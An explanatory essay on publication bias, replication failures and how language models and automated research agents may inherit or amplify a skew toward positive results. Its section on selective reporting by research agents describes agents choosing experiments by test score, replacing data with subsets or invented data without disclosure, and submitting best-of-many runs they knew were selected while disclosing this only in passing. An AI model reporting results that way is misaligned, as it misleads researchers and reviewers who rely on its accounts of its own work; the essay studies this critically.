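*Searching for the bottom of the ego well* (2018) found no sign of ego depletion in data from Many Labs 3, another multi-laboratory project. Vohs, Schmeichel and colleagues ran a still larger test, reported in *A Multisite Preregistered Paradigmatic Test of the Ego-Depletion Effect* (2021). It had 3,531 participants in 36 laboratories, by Mindset Online's count, and also found no meaningful effect. Vohs had long worked with Baumeister, so hostility to the theory is unlikely to explain the result.

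Researchers still disagree about what the near-zero results of the large ego-depletion tests mean. Englert and Bertrams argue that the 2021 test is inconclusive. In *Congratulations, You've Discovered Fatigue*, Inzlicht, a former ego-depletion researcher, considers the question settled and calls the theory a textbook example of the replication crisis. Dang, Xiao and colleagues (2025) reported further multi-laboratory work in *Revisiting Ego Depletion*. An accurate short answer from a model would mention the near-zero results and the dispute over whether the tests' tasks were demanding enough.

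The published examples of models' answers are old. TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that people often get wrong, includes the question of what law of psychology Baumeister's experiments established. The reference answer is that they established none, because they do not replicate. In *Inference-Time Intervention* (2023), a model answered that the experiments show people have "a limited amount of willpower". In *Truth Forest* (2023), Meta's LLaMA 2-Chat named a "law of psychological ego depletion".

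Both papers then shifted the models' internal activity in directions associated with truthful answers, without training them on new text. Afterwards, both models answered that the experiments had established no law. The models could evidently already produce this sceptical answer, but that is weak evidence that they had learned about the failed replications. Neither new answer mentions the replications, and a general push towards denial could have produced the same words. The question is also leading, since it assumes there is a law to name.

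Nobody appears to have published a test of current models on this question, or one that asks a model to design a study of self-control. The second would be more revealing, because models can often state a fact without using it. The proposed sample size would show which effect the design assumes. For 80% power with two groups, the number of people needed in each is roughly

n = 15.7 / d²

| Assumed effect | Source of the assumption | People per group |
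|---|---|---|
| d = 0.62 | Meta-analysis of published studies | about 40 |
| d = 0.15 | Upper end of the 2016 interval | about 700 |
| d = 0.04 | The 2016 estimate | nearly 10,000 |

A model might describe the replication failures accurately in its introduction and then propose 40 people per group, a sample size that would still be based on the inflated effects in the literature.

### Predicting which studies will replicate

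Most findings have no replication to look up, so it would help if language models could tell which ones are likely to hold up. Simpler statistical models have some success at this. In *Predicting the replicability of social science lab experiments*, Altmejd, Dreber and colleagues (2019) trained such models on four large replication projects. The models predicted about 70% of outcomes correctly, roughly as well as markets in which scientists bet on the results, and 71% in a preregistered test on new replications.

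Mottelson and Kontogiorgos (2023), in *Replicating replicability modeling of psychology papers*, re-examined the model that Wu, Yang and Uzzi used to estimate the replicability of more than 14,000 psychology papers. They found duplicate papers in its training data. They also found that its scores tracked features, such as writing style, that don't make a finding replicable. These problems weaken Wu and colleagues' evidence that a paper's citations are unrelated to its replicability, because that evidence comes from the same scores.

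Saynova and colleagues had language models simulate the participants in 14 studies from Many Labs 2, a project that repeated well-known psychology experiments. Mistral 7B had the best F1 score, 77%.

That score covers only 11 of the 14 studies, because the researchers dropped those where the model gave too many unusable answers. The published figures imply that Mistral correctly classified five of the seven studies that had replicated and three of the four that hadn't, or eight out of 11. Always answering "replicates" would have got seven right. Assigning Mistral's six "replicates" verdicts at random would have done at least as well as Mistral about 20% of the time. Saynova and colleagues also tried 15 combinations of model and temperature, a setting that controls how random the answers are, so the best score is partly due to luck.

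Raising the temperature from 0.5 to 1.0 cut GPT-4o's F1 score from 67% to 36%. At low temperatures, the simulated participants sometimes all gave the same answer, which made it impossible to calculate an effect. The researchers counted these cases as failed replications, so a model could get credit for identifying a weak finding just by producing identical answers. When the answers varied only slightly, effect sizes reached as high as 21.6, while none in the Many Labs project exceeded 2.0.

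A simulation can also agree with a human replication on whether a finding replicates but still get the result wrong. Park and colleagues' GPT-3.5 simulations of Many Labs 2 studies included one on disgust and attitudes towards gay couples. The human replication found no effect, while the simulation found an effect in the opposite direction to the original. Both count as failures to replicate, so a yes-or-no score would treat them as agreeing.

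More promisingly, studies whose effect appeared in the simulation had usually replicated with people. In 14 of Saynova and colleagues' 15 combinations, at least 75% of these studies had replicated, compared with 64% of all 14 studies in the set. But only five of the 14 had failed to replicate, which left few chances for a false positive. In the much larger set that Cui and colleagues simulated, models produced significant effects for most of the results that were null in humans. The models' training data may also have included the Many Labs 2 results, which were published in 2018.

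Two larger projects test related skills. In *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (2026), a language model reanalysed the original data from 180 published studies. It produced a usable estimate for 169 of them and reached the original conclusion in 80% of those. This tests whether a result follows from its data, so a chance finding can easily pass. In *ReplicatorBench*, Nguyen, Obadage and colleagues (2026) had AI agents try to replicate 39 studies from SCORE, of which 20 had replicated and 19 had not. The agents could design and run the analyses but struggled to find the new data that a replication needs.

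Neither project tests whether a model can predict from a paper alone if its finding will replicate. SCORE's full set of 164 papers would allow a much better test of this, provided the model's training data ended before the results came out. The accuracy of random guessing typically varies by about 15 percentage points with 11 studies, but by only about 4 with 164 papers.

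## How automated research can reinforce the skew

A researcher who asks a model for a forecast still decides what to study and what to publish. In automated research systems, the model makes many of those decisions. The open-source systems Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2 can go from a topic to a finished machine-learning paper without human help. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) reports that papers from systems like these, with varying amounts of human involvement, have already passed peer review at AI conferences and workshops.

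If the model expects positive results, that expectation could affect every step:

- In a literature search, a query about whether a treatment works may match abstracts that report a benefit better than those that don't.
- When the system proposes hypotheses, it may predict an effect almost every time, as the models that Bao and colleagues tested did.
- When an experiment finds nothing, the system may assume there is a bug and try again, but stop as soon as a result looks good.
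- When it writes the paper, it may omit failed runs or state the finding too broadly.
- When it scores finished papers, it may prefer confident, positive ones, and those scores can decide which ideas it pursues next.

### Chauhan's null result gap

In *Dead Science Walking*, a position paper from June 2026, Kargi Chauhan of the University of California, Santa Cruz, tries to put numbers on this process. Chauhan starts with the null result gap, Δ:

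Δ = share of published hypotheses presented as successful − share of published hypotheses that are true or replicate

For psychology, Chauhan assumes that the literature presents 92% of hypotheses as successful. Of the Open Science Collaboration's 100 replications, 36% gave a significant result, so the gap is 56 percentage points. Chauhan gives no source for the 92%, but it is close to the 96% that Scheel and colleagues found in standard psychology papers.

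The 36% replication rate is a less reliable estimate of the share of hypotheses that are true, because replications can miss real effects. If replications succeed 80% of the time when the hypothesis is true and 2.5% of the time when it is false, a 36% rate implies that about 43% of the hypotheses are true, and the gap is 0.49. If replications detect only 45% of true effects, which can happen when researchers plan them around inflated estimates, about 79% of the hypotheses are true and the gap is 0.13.

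The gap also excludes unpublished studies, because both of its terms cover only published hypotheses. In the earlier example of 1,000 studies, the gap would be zero if every published result were correct, even though 560 null results were missing.

### The amplification index

Chauhan then assigns a multiplier to each of three stages of an automated system: 1.4 for retrieving papers, 1.3 for generating text and 1.2 for evaluating it. Their product is the amplification index:

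1.4 × 1.3 × 1.2 = 2.18

Chauhan chose these multipliers rather than measuring them in a working system. The retrieval multiplier rests partly on the TESS survey experiments, but those showed selection at publication, before any system searches the literature. The evaluation multiplier draws on studies in which models favoured longer answers or whichever answer came first, but neither bias is a preference for positive results.

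Chauhan calls the multipliers first-order estimates and shows that even a multiplier of 1.1 at every stage gives an index of 1.33. But the definition requires each multiplier to be at least 1, so the index cannot show that a system reduces the skew.

The paper also uses one symbol first for the product of the multipliers, 2.18, and then for that product times the psychology gap, 0.56 × 2.18 = 1.22. A gap between two shares can't exceed 1. Chauhan says 1.22 is not a probability and interprets it as a sign of saturation, but it has no clear meaning as a quantity.

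Applying the multiplier to odds avoids this problem. In the earlier example, 66% of published results are positive, or odds of 270 to 140. Multiplying those odds by 2.18 raises the share to 81%, which is at least possible but still depends on the chosen multipliers.

### Summaries and model reviewers

Some of the individual steps have better evidence. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), whom Chauhan cites to support the second multiplier, found that language models' summaries of research overgeneralised in 26% to 73% of cases. The summaries were nearly five times as likely as human ones to broaden a claim. For example, a model might turn "the drug reduced symptoms in 200 adults over eight weeks" into "the drug reduces symptoms".

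A model could overgeneralise null results as well as positive ones, for example by turning "this trial found no significant benefit" into "the drug doesn't work". But when most of the papers a system retrieves report positive results, most of the claims it broadens will be positive too.

*Style over Substance?* (2026) varied how confidently papers were worded while keeping their scientific content the same, then had language models review them. The models preferred the more confident versions, often by enough to change a rejection to an acceptance or the reverse. This could put null results at a disadvantage, because a careful author who finds no effect in a small study will write that the study was too small to tell whether there is one.

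Some model reviewers are also lenient in general. In *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026), 47 of 50 reviews by a Llama model contained phrases such as "highly recommend" or "significant contribution", compared with 44 of 192 human reviews. A GPT model used such phrases in 16 of 50 reviews, much closer to the human rate.

Model reviewers may also favour papers written by models. In *LLM-REVal* (2025), GPT-5.5 accepted 56% of AI-written papers and 47% of matched human-written ones. Human annotators preferred the human-written paper in 56.7% of cases and the AI-written one in 33.3%.

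These experiments varied the wording or authorship of papers but not their results, and leniency could raise the scores of null and positive papers equally. A direct test would give model reviewers two versions of a paper with the same questions, methods and sample sizes, one reporting a significant result and the other a null result. Lee proposes a different experiment to test whether reading about failed research helps model reviewers find flaws. He cites an estimate by Pangram Labs, a company that detects AI-written text, that AI generated 21% of the reviews for ICLR 2026, a leading machine-learning conference.

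### Selective reporting by research agents

Luo and colleagues tested directly whether automated systems select favorable results. Machine-learning researchers normally train a method on one set of data, choose between versions using a second (the validation set), and save a third (the test set) for a single final measurement. Choosing the version with the best test score is like running several trials and publishing only the one with the luckiest result.

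The researchers collected 20 projects from each system, each with five candidate experiments that ranked in the same order on all three sets. They then reversed the test scores, so that the candidate with the best training and validation results had the worst test score. A system that ignored the test set would have kept choosing the same candidates:

| System | Test scores | Chose the best candidate on training and validation | Chose the worst candidate on training and validation |
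|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Laboratory | Original | 78.5% | 1% |
| Agent Laboratory | Reversed | 43.5% | 10% |
| The AI Scientist v2 | Original | 82% | 0% |
| The AI Scientist v2 | Reversed | 31.5% | 49% |

Picking the version of a method with the best test score exaggerates results even if every experiment is sound. Suppose all the versions are equally good and chance gives their scores a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. The best of five will score about 1.2 points too high on average, and the best of 100 about 2.5 points too high.

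This bias can arise without any influence from the scientific literature. Both systems use test scores when choosing between experiments, so a developer could remove much of the problem by hiding those scores until the end.

Luo and colleagues' other tests gave mixed results. When The AI Scientist v2 was given the best existing score for each of 20 benchmarks, 47.1% of its choices came from the easiest group, compared with 18.0% when it wasn't given the scores. Agent Laboratory mostly chose the first four benchmarks on the list, whatever their difficulty. Neither system deliberately reported only the more flattering of two measures. Both sometimes replaced the supplied data with a subset or with invented data, and their papers didn't always disclose this.

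Newer agents also select results, at least on some tasks. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) describes a case study, InnovationEval, in which agents ran many nearly identical training runs and submitted the best result for each dataset. Their working notes showed that they were aware of this selection, but they disclosed it only in passing or not at all. Little of the claimed improvement remained once the evaluator removed the selection that the task did not allow.

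Selective reporting was much rarer in a larger audit led by Carnegie Mellon University. For *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) had nine agents write papers on 15 open problems that scientists had proposed. An AI judge with access to the code and logs found that 114 of the 135 papers failed an integrity check. Alfaqeeh and colleagues broke these verdicts down by criterion and found that agents failed 5% of the checks for selective reporting, compared with 52% of the checks that the paper matched its code. The scientists had fixed much of each research plan in advance, which may have left the agents less room to report selectively.

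Alfaqeeh and colleagues also traced a sample of the papers' numbers by hand. Of 53 unsupported numbers, 47 appeared in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, measure or run. Such mistakes add to the positive skew only if they usually make the proposed method look better.

A supervisor can also ask an agent to report results selectively. *Act As a Real Researcher* (2026), a set of tests for research agents, includes a case in which a supervisor tells the agent to report the one significant result out of 12 experiments and not mention the others. Twelve independent tests of effects that don't exist would produce at least one significant result at the 5% level 46% of the time.

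### Two rounds of the feedback loop

If developers train new models on AI-written papers, a skew in those papers could affect the next generation of research. Whether it grows depends on how the papers are produced. Take the earlier literature of 270 positive and 140 null papers, in a field where 30% of studies really give positive results. In each round, AI systems add papers, and a new model trained on the whole collection expects the share of positive results it finds there. Here are three invented scenarios:

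- **New experiments:** the systems run 1,000 new studies and publish them at the old rates, 90% of positive results and 20% of null ones.
- **New experiments with re-analysis:** the systems also re-analyse null results until some turn positive. The share they convert is a quarter of the success rate they expect, so a system that expects 66% success converts about 16% of its null results.
- **No new experiments:** the systems write 410 papers based only on the existing literature, and Chauhan's multiplier of 2.18 applies to the odds that a paper reports a positive result.

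| Scenario | Positive share at the start | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| New experiments | 66% | 66% | 66% |
| New experiments with re-analysis | 66% | 71% | 73% |
| No new experiments | 66% | 73% | 77% |

In the first scenario, the skew persists but doesn't grow, because each round's data come from the world and pass through the same filter. Expecting positive results makes the skew worse only if it changes what the systems do. With re-analysis, the share of positive results levels off at about 78%, because new experiments keep producing null results and the systems can turn only some of them into positive ones. Without new experiments, the share keeps rising towards 100%.

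In the third scenario, the literature triples in two rounds without any new data. A reader who treated all 1,230 papers as separate studies would greatly overestimate the evidence. Chauhan calls one version of this problem "replication laundering," in which one AI system cites another's claim and it later reappears as if someone had confirmed it. Chauhan acknowledges that there is no direct evidence of this yet.

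Chauhan compares the loop to model collapse, in which models trained repeatedly on their own output gradually lose rarer content. In science, null results and failed replications would be among the first to disappear.

### How cheap replication could shrink the skew

Automation could also make it easier to publish null results. The TESS researchers never wrote up most of their early null results. An AI system can write up a null result with little effort and keep a log of every run, so automated research could provide the complete list of studies that most fields lack. If the systems in the first scenario published all 1,000 studies in each round, the share of positive results in the literature would fall from 66% to 40% after one round and 36% after two.

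Logs also make selective reporting easier to catch. Luo and colleagues had a language model judge whether automated projects had methodological flaws. It was right 51% of the time when it saw only the paper and 74% when it also saw the logs and code. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) reports 53.7% and 81.5% for a later audit by the same team. Agents may also be getting more reliable. In the Carnegie Mellon audit, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra passed the integrity check on 11 of 15 papers, while six of the other agents passed on none.

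AI can also check human research. In *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences*, Claude Opus 4.7 re-analysed published studies and usually reached the original conclusion. However, its effect size was within 0.05 of the published d in only 24% of the studies with a usable estimate.

For 82 of the studies, human analysts had also re-analysed the data. The model agreed with the original conclusion in 95% of these studies, while the human analysts did so in 83%. The model's effect sizes correlated at 0.46 with the published ones but only 0.11 with those from the human re-analyses. Reading the published claim may have influenced the model's choices. The instructions could also explain the difference, since the model had to test the claim as stated, while the human analysts could choose other reasonable methods.

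Two further results suggest that the model did not simply confirm what it had read. The share of its estimates within 0.05 of the original changed by only 4 percentage points when it was asked to find supporting evidence instead of testing the claim sceptically. It also matched the published effect sizes less often when its data came from a replication. Replications usually find weaker effects, so this is expected if its estimates followed the data.

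Re-analyzing a study's data can't reveal unpublished studies or show that a result came from a lucky sample, so fully checking a finding requires new data. In machine learning, an agent can often generate new data by running more code, but the survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) cites a benchmark on which automated systems were still far from reliably reproducing leading papers. In medicine and psychology, new data usually require new patients or participants, so AI reduces only part of the work.

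Selective publication is also more tempting when experiments are easy to run. If a treatment does nothing, a researcher who runs three independent studies has about a 7% chance of getting at least one significant positive result, and that chance rises to 92% with 100 studies. If the researcher published all 100, readers would see about 95 null results and could tell that the treatment probably doesn't work.

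## Adding null results and failed experiments to the training data

Researchers hold many unpublished results, and developers could add some of these to a training corpus. The best evidence that this improves a language model comes from chemistry, where it is easy to record failed reactions and check predictions.

### Failed reactions in a language model

In *Negative chemical data boosts language models in reaction outcome prediction*, Toniato, Vaucher and colleagues (2025) started with a language model that predicts the product of a chemical reaction and represents molecules as strings of letters and symbols. It had been trained on 396,145 reactions from US patents, which mostly describe reactions that worked.

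The researchers wanted to improve the model on a family of reactions that attach a halogen atom, such as bromine, to a ring-shaped molecule. It is hard to predict where on the ring the atom will attach. For training, the researchers had 220 successful reactions. They generated 748 failed ones without laboratory experiments, using a rule that moved the halogen in a known product to a wrong position.

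Fine-tuning trains a model further on chosen examples and makes it more likely to reproduce them, so fine-tuning on the failures would have taught the model to predict the wrong products. Toniato and colleagues instead used the successes and failures to train a classifier to estimate whether a reaction was successful. The language model then generated products, the classifier scored them, and reinforcement learning made high-scoring products more likely.

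They compared this method with ordinary fine-tuning on the successes alone, first with all 220 and then with only 22. Before either kind of training, the model predicted 52.9% of these reactions correctly.

| Successes used | Accuracy after fine-tuning on successes | Accuracy after reinforcement learning with 748 failures added |
|---|---|---|
| 22 | 54.9% | 58.6% |
| 220 | 68.5% | 63.2% |

With 22 successes, the method that used failures scored 3.6 points higher than fine-tuning on the successes alone, or about six more correct answers on a test set of 164 reactions. The scores are averages over five ways of dividing the data, one of which gave poor results with both methods. With 220 successes, fine-tuning on the successes alone scored 5.3 points higher. The 198 extra successes improved fine-tuning by 13.6 points, far more than the 748 failures ever added.

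The two methods differ in both training procedure and data, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the 3.6 points came from the failures. *How to make AI models more accurate*, an article from IBM Research, the team's employer, says the model did "over 10% better". That appears to be the relative improvement from 52.9% to 58.6%, a rise of 5.7 percentage points.

A second test used real laboratory results from equipment that runs many small reactions at once. A reaction counted as a success if its yield was above 1%. When successes were scarce, reinforcement learning raised accuracy from 61.0% to 64.4% on the data researchers used to choose settings, and from 42.7% to 44.1% on separate test data. When all the successes were available, it raised accuracy from 87.7% to 89.1%.

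In *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026) conclude from the halogen experiment that failure records are most valuable when successes are scarce. The better of the two methods changed somewhere between 3.4 and 34 failures per success. Publication bias makes failures scarce instead. In psychology, 96% of standard articles support their first hypothesis, so a model trained on them has many successes and very few failures in its training data.

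Bisht and colleagues also describe a chemistry experiment that is closer to publication bias than the halogen experiment and, unlike it, isolates the effect of the outcome mix. Felix Strieth-Kalthoff and his team trained models on reaction data, then changed the mix of outcomes to match the published literature, which favours successes. The correlation between predicted and actual outcomes fell from 0.78 to 0.49, and the damage was worse with smaller training sets. These were specialised chemistry models, so the result doesn't show how much the same change would affect a general language model.

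### What laboratory notebooks add

Chemists began using notebook failures this way before large language models existed. Alexander Norquist, a chemist at Haverford College, estimated that a paper reporting five successful reactions might rest on a hundred attempts. In 2016 he and his colleagues, led by Paul Raccuglia, trained a model on reactions from the laboratory's old notebooks and released a database of more than 4,000 reactions. The model predicted which conditions would produce vanadium selenite crystals. ChemistryViews reported that in tests with new ingredients, 89% of the reactions the model recommended succeeded, compared with 78% of those that experienced chemists chose.

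This result compares a model with people, not models trained with and without failures. It therefore doesn't measure how much the failures helped, although it is often cited as proof of their value. Some failures were essential, because a model trained only on successes can't learn what separates them from failures, but we can't work out how many were needed from the 11-point lead.

Three years later, some of the same researchers found that recording failures does not correct chemists' bias toward popular reagents. In *Anthropogenic biases in chemical reaction data hinder exploratory inorganic synthesis*, Jia, Lynch and colleagues (2019) looked at which amines, a class of organic molecules, chemists had used to make a family of crystals. Of the 415 amines, 70 accounted for 79% of the published structures. To see whether the popular amines worked better, the team ran 548 reactions under randomly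 chosen conditions. At least one reaction succeeded for 17 of 27 popular amines and for 21 of 28 that chemists rarely or never used.

Jia and colleagues trained some models on 467 reactions that people had chosen and others on 370 random reactions. Both datasets included failures. On 110 new reactions, the best model trained on random reactions was right 79% of the time, compared with 69% for the best model trained on human-chosen ones. Always predicting failure would have been right 63% of the time.

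The model trained on human choices also predicted failure too often. It identified only 46% of the reactions that worked, while the other model identified 85%. The two models disagreed on 23 reactions. The model trained on human choices predicted that all 23 would fail, but 16 of them worked. *Guiding materials discovery using reaction informatics*, a talk on this research, reports that leaving out failures had the opposite effect and made models overconfident. Adding failures can therefore correct that overconfidence but leave a model too likely to predict failure for anything researchers seldom try.

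Norquist and his colleague Joshua Schrier later moved to randomised experiments, robots and software that records each step. In *Rolling the dice again* (Springer Nature Communities), they explain that notebooks leave out too much: "We observe less than we should, write down less than we observe".

Automated laboratories avoid part of this problem because they record every outcome in the same way. In *Robust out-of-distribution prediction of Buchwald–Hartwig reactions*, Neves, Hao and colleagues (2026) combined 11,300 new results with published ones to get about 27,500 examples of a reaction that drug companies often use. They then chose 11 pairs of ingredients that had previously failed to react and tested four sets of conditions recommended by their model for each pair. Ten of the 11 pairs reacted.

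Six of the 11 had failed only once before, so some may have been easy to rescue. The rescues still show that even in chemistry, a failure under one set of conditions doesn't prove that a reaction is impossible.

Neves and colleagues also report that the variety of the data predicted a model's accuracy on unfamiliar reactions better than the amount did. Their variety score, which includes some credit for size, correlated at 0.79 with one measure of accuracy, compared with 0.60 for size alone. When they compared rankings instead, size was slightly ahead, 0.48 to 0.45, so the evidence for variety is weaker than it first appears.

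### Why a null study is harder to learn from

A failed reaction fits on one line of a table, with the ingredients, the conditions and the yield. A null study in medicine or psychology needs more explanation, because its meaning depends on how many people took part, whether they took the drug as instructed, and whether the questionnaire could detect a change. No one appears to have run an experiment like Toniato and colleagues' on reports of such studies.

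The three classes of failure in Lee's proposed experiment are an attempt to capture some of these differences:

- **Type A, flawed method:** the researchers used the wrong statistical test, recruited too few people or ignored a known confounding factor.
- **Type B, sound null:** a well-designed study with enough participants found no effect.
- **Type C, ambiguous:** nobody can tell whether the effect is absent or the study was poorly done.

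Lee thinks Type B results are almost always worth publishing, but Type A failures are worth publishing only if the mistake is common enough that a warning would help others. He acknowledges that nobody has tested whether people can apply the classes consistently or whether a model learns more from failures when they are classified.

This scheme handles the unpublished antidepressant trial badly. The trial is a Type A failure under Lee's definition because it had only 42% power, but the team ran it carefully, and its low estimate would correct the published one. A developer who discarded underpowered null trials but kept underpowered positive ones would recreate publication bias in the training corpus.

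The class can also depend on the true effect size, which nobody knows. If the drug's true effect were d = 0.5, the same trial would have had 94% power and would have counted as a sound study.

Instead of discarding small null studies, a reader can give them less weight. Suppose the drug is equally likely to have an effect of d = 0.25 or no effect at all. If it does nothing, a trial gives a null result 95% of the time. If it works, the chance of a null result is 1 minus the power. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that the drug works after one null result:

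P(works | null) = (1 − power) / [(1 − power) + 0.95]

| Patients per group | Power | Probability that the drug works after a null result |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 24% | 44% |
| 100 | 42% | 38% |
| 250 | 80% | 17% |
| 400 | 94% | 6% |

A null result from the trial with 100 patients per group should lower the probability that the drug works from 50% to 38%. With 250 per group, it should fall to 17%. A model that learned to read both null results as "the drug doesn't work" would draw far too strong a conclusion from the smaller trial.

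Doubts about how well a study was run weaken a null result further. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the trial with 250 patients per group could not have detected a benefit because something went wrong, such as patients not taking their pills. The chance of a null result from a drug that works then rises from 20% to about 43% (0.7 × 20% + 0.3 × 95%). After a null result, the probability that the drug works is 31% instead of 17%, which is the practical difference between a Type C result and a Type B one.

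A training document could carry most of this information by giving the estimate and its confidence interval, instead of just calling the result non-significant.

### Where the missing results are

Several kinds of record contain results that journals lack, but each leaves something out:

| Source | Example | Bias that remains | Can developers train on it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial registries | ClinicalTrials.gov, the US registry, lists over half a million studies, a minority of them with results | Some sponsors never post results | Mostly yes, since the records are free to download and reuse |
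| Registered reports | 170 in O'Mahony's comparison | Researchers may choose the format for riskier questions | Depends on each article's licence |
| Replication projects | 274 claims in SCORE | They mostly repeat positive findings | Depends on the licences for the papers and data |
| Null-result journals | *Journal of Unsolved Questions*, published twice a year since 2011 | They select for null results | Depends on the licence, even when reading is free |
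| Theses | University repositories | Abandoned projects rarely produce a thesis | Often needs the author's permission or a copyright exception |
| Laboratory records | Haverford's 4,000 reactions, and over 39,000 from industry | People choose what to try and what to write down | Only if the owner releases them |

The copyright rules for using these sources vary. In the European Union, a 2019 directive lets developers mine text they can lawfully read, unless the owner has reserved that right. In the United States, it depends on whether training counts as fair use, which courts decide case by case. Copyright protects the wording of a paper but not the facts in it, so developers could also write their own short account of each result. Accounts written in plain sentences would also pass filters like Olmo 3's, which remove table-heavy documents.

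Biomedicine already has a large dataset of negative results, NegBioDB, which combines 32.9 million entries from 12 sources and grades them by strength of evidence. Its licence permits commercial reuse with attribution if adapted versions carry the same licence. About 30.5 million entries record that a compound did not act on a particular protein, and 2.2 million concern pairs of proteins that do not interact. Only 132,925 concern failed clinical trials. Most of the database therefore resembles the labelled outcomes in chemistry more than the arguments in medical papers.

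The collection includes tests for existing models, but these don't show that training on the collection improves a language model's expectations about new trials.

Even a complete set of missing results might change those expectations very little. In the earlier example of 1,000 studies, the published results were 270 positive and 140 null, and the missing ones were 30 positive and 560 null. Suppose the abstract, the paper, reviews and news stories state each published result 20 times, while a registry record states each recovered result once. The corpus then contains

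270 × 20 + 30 = 5,430 statements of positive results

140 × 20 + 560 = 3,360 statements of null results

Adding every missing study to the corpus lowers the positive share only from 66% to 62%, although the true share is 30%. The recovered results would need to appear in longer documents or be repeated more often to have more influence.

A model could also learn to expect null results only in certain kinds of documents. If nearly every article in a null-result journal reports a null result, the model can learn to expect one there and still predict 66% after an ordinary methods section. Developers could reduce this risk by writing up the recovered positive and null results in the same format, so that the model can't infer the outcome from the format.

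### Proposals for databases and disclosure

In *Dead Science Walking*, Chauhan proposes a database of null results for AI research systems to search and learn from. Each record would include the hypothesis, protocol, outcome, effect size, confidence interval, source and a link to the preregistration. The confidence interval would let a model distinguish a weak null result from a strong one. Chauhan presents the database as a companion to a 2025 article in *PLOS Biology*, in which 43 authors called for changes that would make more null and negative results public.

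Chauhan also proposes that conferences and journals require a "training corpus card" for AI-assisted research. The card would list the system's sources, how it handles retracted papers, its knowledge cutoff, and whether its own papers can enter the corpus. It would also state null-result coverage, the share of recorded claims whose outcome was null, negative or a failed replication. A sample card for an imaginary chemistry system lists this share as 8%.

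Coverage is hard to interpret without knowing how often studies fail. In the example of 1,000 studies, 70% of all results were null, but only 34% of published results were, which could look like good coverage to someone who saw only that figure. A card would be more useful if it also estimated the percentage of all results that were null, though in most fields nobody knows it.

Other proposals focus on research done by machines, where recording failures takes less effort. Bisht and colleagues want AI systems to register each hypothesis in a public repository before testing it. A program can do this automatically, so someone would have to deliberately leave a hypothesis out. The repository would collect unsuccessful attempts for later models to learn from. As with trial registries, though, some results might never be posted.

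In *Scaling Science*, Ding (2026) proposes a network of automated laboratories that would share failed and puzzling results as soon as they passed quality checks, without waiting for a paper. Each record would include the conditions and procedure as well as the result. Ding argues that laboratories should keep even results with no present use, because later evidence can explain them. For example, an antibody that shows no detectable binding to its target may bind weakly or may be unstable. Measurements on related antibodies could later show which explanation is right, and the result would then no longer belong to Lee's ambiguous class.

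Neither Bisht and colleagues nor Ding reports a working version. Some chemists are trying to do without failure records. *Positivity is All You Need (PAYN)* (2025) applies positive-unlabelled learning, which treats known successes as positive and other examples as unknown rather than failed. This lets a model learn from a literature that reports mostly successes, but any such method needs assumptions about how chemists chose which successes to report.

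### Cost, secrecy and credit

Writing up a failed study takes time that a researcher could spend on a new one. Researchers rarely report the failed attempts that usually precede a successful recipe for a porous material, so Moosavi, Chidambaram and colleagues (2019) had to reconstruct them for *Capturing chemical intuition in synthesis of metal-organic frameworks*. The review *Boosting Computational Catalysis and Chemical Reactivity with Artificial Intelligence* suggests that electronic notebooks would make reporting easier but says the change in habits will probably take a long time.

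Researchers who write up a null result may struggle to publish it. According to an abstract from the Peer Review Congress, a conference on scientific publishing, journals often reject negative biomedical results, and some of these results end up in supplements. Lee adds that researchers gain little from the effort unless hiring and promotion committees count it. A new journal alone would also not reach the null results that researchers never write up, which made up most of the null results in the early TESS experiments.

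Companies have a further reason to withhold failed experiments, because a list of them can save a competitor months of work. Lee lists intellectual property and competition among the problems his proposal doesn't solve. Still, the owner of the 39,000 industrial reactions did release them after keeping them proprietary, and Toniato and colleagues used them for their second test. Companies may be more willing to share results about a common reaction than about a drug they are still developing.

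Quality may be the hardest problem. Lee warns that a large number of careless failure reports could be worse than the current lack of reports. A laboratory can get a null result by using a spoiled reagent, and an AI system can get one from a bug in its code. If universities began to reward null results, researchers could also produce them easily by running studies too small to find anything. A study of the antidepressant with ten patients per group would almost always give a null result, and readers would learn almost nothing about the drug from it.

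## Giving replications and registered reports more weight, and labelling retracted papers

A developer who can't obtain the missing studies can still change how much each published one counts in training. The developer can also label documents, so that a model can distinguish a registered report from an ordinary paper, or a retracted paper from a sound one. Nobody appears to have tested either remedy on publication bias, so the evidence comes from the theory of weighted samples and from training experiments on repeated text, source labels and false statements.

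### Weighting each study by its chance of publication

Inverse-probability weighting applies the earlier division by publication probability to each paper separately. A published study counts in proportion to one over its publication probability, so in the example of 1,000 studies the weights are 1/0.9 for positive results and 1/0.2 for null ones:

| Result | Papers published | Weight | Weighted count | Studies actually run |
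|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 270 | 1.11 | 300 | 300 |
| Null | 140 | 5 | 700 | 700 |

The method works because a study with probability s of being published counts 1/s times if it is published. Its expected count is therefore s × 1/s = 1, whatever its result.

To use the weights in training, a developer would multiply the loss on each paper by that paper's weight. Training would then favour a model that predicts the correct rate of positive results, 30%, over one that predicts 66%. Without weights, the average loss is 0.91 for the 30% prediction and 0.64 for the 66% prediction. With weights, the losses are 0.61 and 0.88.

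The correction costs precision, because the 140 null papers carry 70% of the total weight. Statisticians measure the loss with the effective sample size:

(sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights) = 1,000² / (270 × 1.11² + 140 × 5²) ≈ 261

The weighted average of 410 papers is therefore about as reliable as a plain average of 261. Stronger selection makes the weighted average less reliable. Briggs and colleagues inferred that positive results in political science were 26 times as likely to be published as null ones. At that ratio, about 24 null papers would appear beside the 270 positive ones, and the weighted average of those 294 papers would be about as reliable as a plain average of 49.

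If each positive study also generates three times as much text as a null one, text about null results needs 13.5 times the weight of text about positive results, instead of 4.5 times.

### Where the weights fail

Developers rarely know how likely studies are to be published. Ensinck and Lakens examined 315 registrations on the Open Science Framework, a site where researchers file study plans. They identified 169 research studies, 104 of which had been published, and estimated a publication rate of 58% for all the site's registrations before November 2017.

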